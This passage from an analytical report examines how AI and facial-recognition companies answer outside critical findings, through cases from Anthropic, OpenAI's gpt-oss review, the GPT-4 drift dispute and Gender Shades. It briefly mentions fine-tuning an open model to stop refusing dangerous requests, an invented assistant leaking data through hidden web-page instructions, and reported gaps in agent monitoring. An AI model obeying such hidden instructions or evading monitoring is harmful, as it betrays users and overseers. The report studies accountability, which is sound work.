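The "partly" for Anthropic's standards is based on its own publications. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions it uses on Claude.ai, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5, by 94% to 89%. GPT-5 was therefore tested without some of its usual instructions, which is close to what Anthropic later complained about. Anthropic did warn readers that such differences could affect the results, and Gemini scored 97% even without instructions. It raised the issue a year before doing so helped its own case, but it still put the ranking at the top of its post.

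In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* reported that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 election prompts, half of them attempts at misuse. It added that deployed models have further monitoring and a system prompt, which implies that this test also ran without some of these protections. Anthropic could accept this score and question IFPG's without contradiction if the missing protections can only improve Claude's answers. But none of the April figures measures whether Claude gets deadlines right, so they provide little evidence for or against IFPG's finding.

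IFPG's answer is the right kind of evidence, but it needs numbers to support the word "comparable". Suppose Claude got ten of 30 questions wrong through the API and six of 30 wrong on the web. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it would also be consistent with the web version being better by 20 percentage points or more. IFPG may also have compared only the text of the answers, which would leave out the banner that Claude.ai shows people who ask about voting. The banner links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service, and helps a voter discover that a deadline is wrong, although it doesn't correct the answer itself.

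Anthropic may have missed a stronger objection, about when Dewey Square Group collected its data. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported on 17 October that Claude would begin using official state voting information later that month, so answers collected before the change might not represent what voters saw in the final days. Anthropic could have given the date of the change and asked when the group had collected its answers. It had earlier told reporters that it would "welcome the opportunity to review the underlying data" behind a critical study of news accuracy, as quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

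Nobody can recreate the test now, because the deadlines have passed. IFPG could still settle much of the argument by publishing both sets of Claude's answers with their dates. Until then, Anthropic's objection is reason enough to doubt the exact figure for Claude, but not to dismiss it.

Microsoft's reply is harder to assess because it is so short. It fits limiting because it presents the problem as already dealt with. Amazon gave a better reply in a similar position. After Schaul and Duncan found errors in voter guides from its Alexa assistant, the company said it had identified the cause and paused the feature. Anyone with an Alexa device could check whether the feature was paused by asking for a guide.

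### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4's drift

A 2023 dispute shows what a good objection looks like, although the objection came from outside academics rather than OpenAI. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers and at producing code that ran. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money, which the company denied. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, news outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

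In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can do the task. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime and the June version nearly always guessed that it was composite, so much of the apparent collapse in GPT-4's score came from a change in which answer it guessed.

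They also found a scoring problem in the code test. The June version tended to add other text to its code, and the test counted that as a failure because the whole response would not run as a program. They say nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does well on the tests. They named specific errors, and others could check the objection because Chen and colleagues had made the experiments easy to reproduce and Narayanan and Kapoor explained how they had chosen their own numbers. They also dismissed a favourable result for the same reason, since GPT-3.5 had seemed to improve at the same task. They did not say what would change their minds, though testing a balanced set of numbers was the obvious next step. The question about internal knowledge hardly applies because they had no inside information.

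Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers, requiring the code to work when tested, and citing the critics' similar findings. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The June version labelled about 99% of the numbers composite, so the critics were right that it was mostly guessing.

Narayanan and Kapoor were less clearly right about the March version. It scored 84% on a set that was half prime, so it must have correctly identified at least 68% of the composites. The results probably differed because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones such as even numbers. The critics' claim that all the models were "equally awful" therefore also depended on the choice of numbers.

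The broader disagreement was about what the results meant. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour, which developers can change with a little further training. In a later talk, they said the study gave no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). They accepted that such changes can break products built on the model. Zou, who co-wrote the study, agreed that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

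The behaviour did change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. By contrast, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers to another mathematics task changed between March and June. OpenAI would have been right to reply in 2023 that the prime-number test was flawed, but wrong to conclude that users were imagining the change.

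### The missing study

To test whether Gillespie's layers describe AI companies' replies, researchers would have to follow many findings from publication to outcome. They should first list every outside finding about a chosen group of companies over, say, two years, including invited tests, uninvited research, reports of single flaws and investigations after incidents. They should choose their sample from this list before looking for replies. If they started from published replies, they would miss the findings that companies ignored, and avoiding would look rarer than it is. Starting from press coverage would also skew the sample, since journalists prefer dramatic findings.

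For each finding, the researchers would collect and date everything the company said publicly in the first 90 days. This would show whether companies move from avoiding to delegitimising to limiting as coverage grows.

#### Coders who do not know the outcome

One team would code the replies without knowing whether the finding proved correct or what the company did later. A coder who knows that a company fixed the fault may read its reply too generously. The researchers should also remove company names, though coders will recognise some cases and should record when they do. A separate team would check the outcomes without reading the replies.

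The coders would need categories for the defensive tactics, sound objections, plain acceptance and replies that fit none of these. They should be able to give one reply several codes. For each of the five tests, they would answer yes, no or "cannot be judged". They should have the test logs or a specialist's assessment of the logs so that they can tell rationalising from fair explanation, which the hospital coders could not do.

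Measures of agreement between coders have to account for chance agreement. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of replies as stereotyping. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82% of replies, mostly because both would leave the same replies unmarked. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.5.

AI models could help code the replies, but they have a conflict of interest when the reply comes from their own developer. In its study of political bias, Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers and compared Claude's grades with GPT-5's. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise had agreed 85% of the time. But models can agree because they make the same mistake, so people should code a large sample independently.

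#### Favourable findings as a control group

The study also needs outside findings that are favourable to the companies. Without them, researchers could not tell whether a company that criticises a test's method has high standards or simply dislikes the result. Specialists would first read each test's methods with the results removed and list the flaws. The researchers could then compare how companies reply to favourable and critical findings with the same flaw. Suppose 100 critical tests and 100 favourable ones all used an API. If companies mentioned this in their replies to 40 of the critical tests and two of the favourable ones, that would be strong evidence of a double standard.

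However, reporters rarely ask a company to respond to good news, so a company that says nothing about a favourable test has not necessarily accepted it. The fairest comparison would use favourable findings that the companies chose to promote, because a company that repeats a result in its own announcement has had a good opportunity to mention the flaws.

#### Outcomes at a fixed date

Researchers should set the dates for checking outcomes in advance, so that nobody can stop when the results look convenient. They need two dates because models change. Soon after publication, an independent team would repeat the original test on the same version to learn whether the finding was right. A year later, it would test the current version on new examples to learn whether the fault remained, and look for changes that it could trace to the finding. The later test alone would not be enough, because if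 it found no fault, the company might have repaired a real one or the fault might never have existed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for systems that repeatedly question models on many topics and record the answers, which would make both checks easier.

The study would have to be large. If companies repaired 20% of the faults they answered with avoiding and 35% of those they answered with limiting, researchers would need about 140 findings in each group, or more than 400 across the three layers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to compare findings of similar severity and difficulty.

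#### Results that would count against the model

The model would be of little use for judging AI companies if trained coders with access to the logs still could not agree on which replies were delegitimising and which were sound objections. A milder failure would be if coders recognised the tactics reliably but the tactics did not group into the three layers. For instance, companies that question a critic's motives might be just as likely to announce a quick fix as to ridicule the critic. The list of tactics would still be useful, but sorting them into layers would add little.

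Evidence could also challenge the order of the layers. If each layer concedes more than the one before, repairs should be least common after avoiding and most common after limiting. If repairs were equally common after all three, that would suggest that the concessions are only verbal. If companies moved backwards through the layers as often as forwards in successive replies, researchers should drop the idea that the layers are stages in time, although the classification could still be useful.

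A company may reply defensively to a false finding, or reply defensively and still fix problems. Neither case would count against Gillespie's model, which rules out neither.

The most serious challenge comes from the control group, companies' replies to questions about favourable findings. If companies evaded and redirected just as much in those replies, the coders would probably be measuring press-office habits rather than resistance to unwelcome information.

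## What companies changed after critical findings

A company can write a reply in an afternoon, but retraining a model or changing how it tests products takes much longer. Its later actions are therefore better evidence of whether it took a finding seriously. Suppose 90% of companies that intend to repair a fault say they take it seriously, and so do 80% of those that don't intend to. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it is almost useless as evidence. If 60% of the first group and 15% of the second pass an outside retest a year later, passing has a likelihood ratio of 4.

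The 15% might pass because an update they had already planned happened to fix the fault. In the hospital study, Gillespie and Reader could trace only 16 changes to a patient's account, partly because hospitals had already planned some of the other improvements they reported. A company may also fix a fault without telling anyone, or only because of bad publicity. Customers benefit whatever the motive, but a fix that follows bad publicity is weak evidence of how the company will treat a finding that gets no press coverage. If the finding is wrong, the right response may be to change nothing.

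### Westrum's six responses

In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004), the sociologist Ron Westrum lists six ways organisations respond to signs of trouble. The table applies them to the invented coding assistant.

| Response | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Silences or punishes whoever raises the problem | The company threatens to sue the university team |
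| Encapsulation | Keeps the message from people who could act on it | The legal department files the report and tells no engineers |
| Public relations | Presents the problem in a better light | The company says that every such assistant has this weakness |
| Local fix | Repairs the reported case | Engineers block the team's web page |
| Global fix | Repairs the same fault wherever it occurs | Engineers protect all the company's products against hidden instructions |
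| Inquiry | Looks for the underlying cause | The company finds out why its own tests missed the leaks |

The first three overlap with Gillespie's layers because they deal with the criticism. The last three deal with the fault, and outsiders can seldom tell them apart from the first reply.

Westrum's example of inquiry is Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts. In 1999 a urologist noticed two patients who had prostate cancer although their biopsies had come back clear. The hospital rechecked 279 biopsies and found that two pathologists had misread 20 of them. It then announced that it would hire consultants to recheck about 6,000 more, and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. A local fix would have covered only the urologist's two patients. The example could equally well illustrate a global fix, since most of the effort went into finding every error, and Westrum does not say whether the hospital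 learned why the pathologists had made them.

Encapsulation can be deadly. After an ATR-42 airliner crashed in Italy, pressure from the French aviation industry helped produce an accident report that avoided blaming anyone. There was no worldwide alert about a fault that could make a wing dip suddenly. Westrum thinks this may have contributed to the later crash in Illinois of an ATR-72, a larger model from the same manufacturer.

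Westrum associates suppression with organisations whose leaders care most about personal power, and global fixes and inquiry with those that focus on their mission. But Westrum acknowledges that systematic tests of this theory are rare. One study suggested that cooperation in intensive care units reduced deaths, but a follow-up did not support this. The six responses are still useful for describing what an organisation did about one problem, whatever its general culture. An organisation can use more than one of them. According to Westrum, the Canadian authorities used encapsulation, public relations and local fixes when they suspected in the early 1980s that HIV had contaminated the blood supply.

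Westrum also gives a reason not to judge learning by the number of faults an organisation reports. In a study of eight hospital departments, the one with the most error reports had ten times as many as the one with the fewest, and reporting was highest where nursing supervisors encouraged openness. The department with the most reports was probably not making ten times as many mistakes. Similarly, an AI company that improves its monitoring may disclose more incidents the following year.

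### OpenAI's changes to its gpt-oss safety tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models that anyone can download and modify. A company cannot recall such a model, and people who download it can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested this risk before release by training the larger model to comply with unsafe requests and to do better at biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" danger level in the company's safety framework.

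METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang commented on a draft of the method as outside reviewers. They could recommend additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, but only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR, which published its own account in October 2025, did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

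METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a comparison between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper, which showed how the company had followed up one recommendation. OpenAI asked for the cut because drafts are confidential, but it deprived readers of evidence about what the company had changed.

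METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Subject | Recommendations | Adopted in full |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI partly adopted one more of METR's recommendations and did not adopt the other eight. It gave METR its reasons for those eight, but METR's account does not include them. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including 9 of 12 highly urgent ones. By METR's count, it made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. That would leave only five recommendations from the other reviewers but six highly urgent ones, so OpenAI and METR must have counted or ranked some recommendations differently.

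The most informative changes concern ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated models' performance and reran it on all the models. It also trained the attacker's version of the model on procedures with deliberate mistakes, and wrote a new test based on unpublished procedures. The extra training could have pushed the model over the High threshold and made the release harder to defend, so a company that only wanted a reassuring result would have had little reason to do it.

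OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for the High level. It first said it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it had set them. The model card includes an indicative threshold of 36.4% for the new test, but no explanation of how the results of the different tests combine into a verdict.

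In the model card, OpenAI also explains why it refused three highly urgent recommendations. It does not say who made them, and METR does not list any of its own urgent recommendations as refused outright.

- One reviewer wanted every test to give the model several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI said it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from more.
- One wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI said the test measured something its other tests did not, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
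- One wanted to know how far an open model could help an attacker by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would show little.

The three refusals read mainly as disagreement, because each gives a specific technical reason. The third is the most convincing. The first is hard to reconcile with a warning elsewhere in the model card that better scaffolding, meaning the software and procedures around the model, "could substantially increase observed performance" in the hacking tests. The second was convenient for OpenAI, because the models had not passed ProtocolQA and dropping it might have made a High rating more likely. But all the models also fell short on the new test, so the rating might have stayed the same. Outsiders could settle this if OpenAI published its criteria, and its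 failure to do so looks more defensive than any of the refusals.

OpenAI also had a good answer to a less welcome finding from SecureBio, that the attacker's version of gpt-oss-120b generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison. This suggested that the release might give attackers something new. OpenAI replied that two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had since caught up. Others can check this because both models are public. In at least one of the comparisons, OpenAI tested the rival models without web browsing or extra training, which would tend to understate their abilities and make OpenAI's argument harder to prove.

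On Westrum's scale, OpenAI's response went beyond a local fix because the corrected test and the new test can be used on later models. It fell short of an inquiry, which the terms of the review hardly allowed.

More recent changes are harder to classify. After outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in October 2026, the company said it had widened that monitoring. The same month, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. That change was also broad, but it followed the company's own discovery. Another outside test could show how well either measure works.

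### Gender Shades and the retest

In an older case, unlike the recent ones, the same outsiders took measurements before and after the companies responded. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) guessed whether a face was male or female. Buolamwini assembled more than 1,200 photographs with a better balance of sexes and skin tones than the usual test sets, and a dermatologic surgeon helped classify the skin tones.

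MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that the three programs each misidentified the gender of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, compared with 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin, two of the programs had error rates above 46%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, without the companies' names, and published it with the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three again in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small facial-recognition company.

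| Company | Named in 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three of the companies named in 2018 had released new versions, and their largest improvements were for the group the audit had shown to be worst served. This looks like a response to the audit, but at least one company, IBM, had begun work on its new model well before it received the paper. Ruchir Puri of IBM told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had worked on the model for eight to nine months, and that it "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. He added that IBM had also addressed her questions directly and tried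 her benchmark. The audit may have influenced the final model without being the reason IBM built it, so the improvement can't be clearly traced to the audit.

IBM's case also shows why outsiders should do the retest. On its own reconstruction of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every face the software detected and accepted whichever answer it rated as more likely. Both figures can be correct, but IBM's leaves out the faces that the software classified with less confidence.

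Lower error rates also do not show that the companies had fixed the whole class of problem. The researchers had not shared their photographs, but the 2018 paper gave enough detail for others to rebuild the set, so a company could have tuned its software to those faces. The test covered only one task, guessing someone's sex. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 programs, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

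### Amazon's objections

Amazon was selling its software, Rekognition, to police forces. The day after the retest became public in January 2019, its cloud computing business replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. The post was by Matt Wood, who managed the AI business there, and called the research "misleading". It made four main objections:

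1. The researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses features such as sex, but drew conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to a person.
2. They had not stated the confidence threshold they used, although Amazon told police to use 99%.
3. They had tested an old version, which Amazon had significantly improved in November 2018.
4. Amazon's own tests gave different results. On more than 12,000 photographs, it found no significant difference between six ethnic groups in how accurately the software guessed sex. In a separate test of recognition at the 99% threshold, it found no false matches against a million images.

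Buolamwini answered most of these points in an online post. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, she argued that developers should check any system that analyses faces for bias, and that police can use a guess about sex to narrow a search. She added that a system can report high confidence in a wrong answer, and that many users never change the default settings. She also asked how many customers had moved to the new version. Amazon, she pointed out, had not described the people in its test photographs in enough detail for anyone to assess the test.

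Other researchers defended the study in an open letter, writing that "ethnicity cannot be used as a proxy for skin type", DevClass reports. This weakens Amazon's test, because skin tone varies widely within groups such as South Asians. The researchers also noted that IBM and Microsoft had reproduced comparable results, whereas Amazon said it could not.

Amazon's first objection is partly sound. An error rate for guessing sex is not an error rate for identifying suspects, and the paper invited confusion by describing its subject as "commercial facial recognition products". Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told Congress that recognition is one of several related facial-analysis tasks. That is a reason to worry about both recognition and sex classification, but it does not make their error rates interchangeable. However, Amazon's distinction does not refute the finding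 that its software misjudged the sex of nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

The second objection fails the same-standard test. Amazon complained that the researchers had not given their threshold, but did not give one for its own test of guessing people's sex. Its 99% threshold was advice to police on recognition, and at least one police customer was not following it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", although it later explained that it used matches only as leads. Amazon's claim of no false matches is also incomplete, because a strict threshold avoids false matches partly by rejecting some true ones.

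The third objection was a good reason to test again, but it was not evidence that the August results were wrong, and customers had already received answers from the old version. If the November version was better, Amazon had improved the software before the retest became public. Buolamwini had written to the company the previous June, but the passage FedScoop quotes is about police abuse of the software, which she thought possible even if it were flawless. This is too little evidence to show that her criticism prompted the update.

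Amazon's reply mixed sound objections with delegitimising. The company gave reasons for its objections and offered to work with the researchers and NIST, but it also put the word "tests" in quotation marks and accused the researchers of spreading false conclusions through the news media.

### The pause in police use

In June 2020 Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a year. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021) notes that the announcement came at the height of the protests over the killing of George Floyd. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" (Common Dreams, 2021) without giving a reason. Reuters, which first reported the extension, mentioned that Amazon had contested the research on skin tone.

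The protests probably explain the timing of Amazon's restriction better than a late acceptance of the audit does. IBM and Microsoft also restricted police use of their software in June 2020, and they had responded to Buolamwini very differently than Amazon had. In Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), IBM describes "a very fruitful relationship" with her. The audits may still have mattered by giving the protesters and shareholders evidence to use.

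The pause also does not fit Westrum's scale well. It went further than a local fix because it withdrew the product from a whole group of customers, but it did not require Amazon to correct anything in the software.

### What the comparison can show

The retest compares companies the researchers had named earlier with companies they had not, so it does not measure the effect of a defensive reply. Amazon published its objections five months after the August 2018 test, so they cannot have caused the errors recorded in it.

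The comparison is weak even as a test of the effect of naming companies. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos with the same photographs in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as much. The researchers also chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon because it was selling to police and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with *Gender Shades*.

These few cases suggest that a company's public reply is a poor guide to how much it will improve its software. Kairos publicly took the 2018 findings seriously, yet its software misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women that August. Megvii seemed the least responsive of the three companies named in 2018, but its error rate for that group fell the most, by about 30 percentage points. But the researchers looked only at English-language sources and may have missed what Megvii said in Chinese.

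A brief search found no similar retest from 2025 or 2026 that covered several AI vendors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined ChatGPT again in those years, but that is one company's product.
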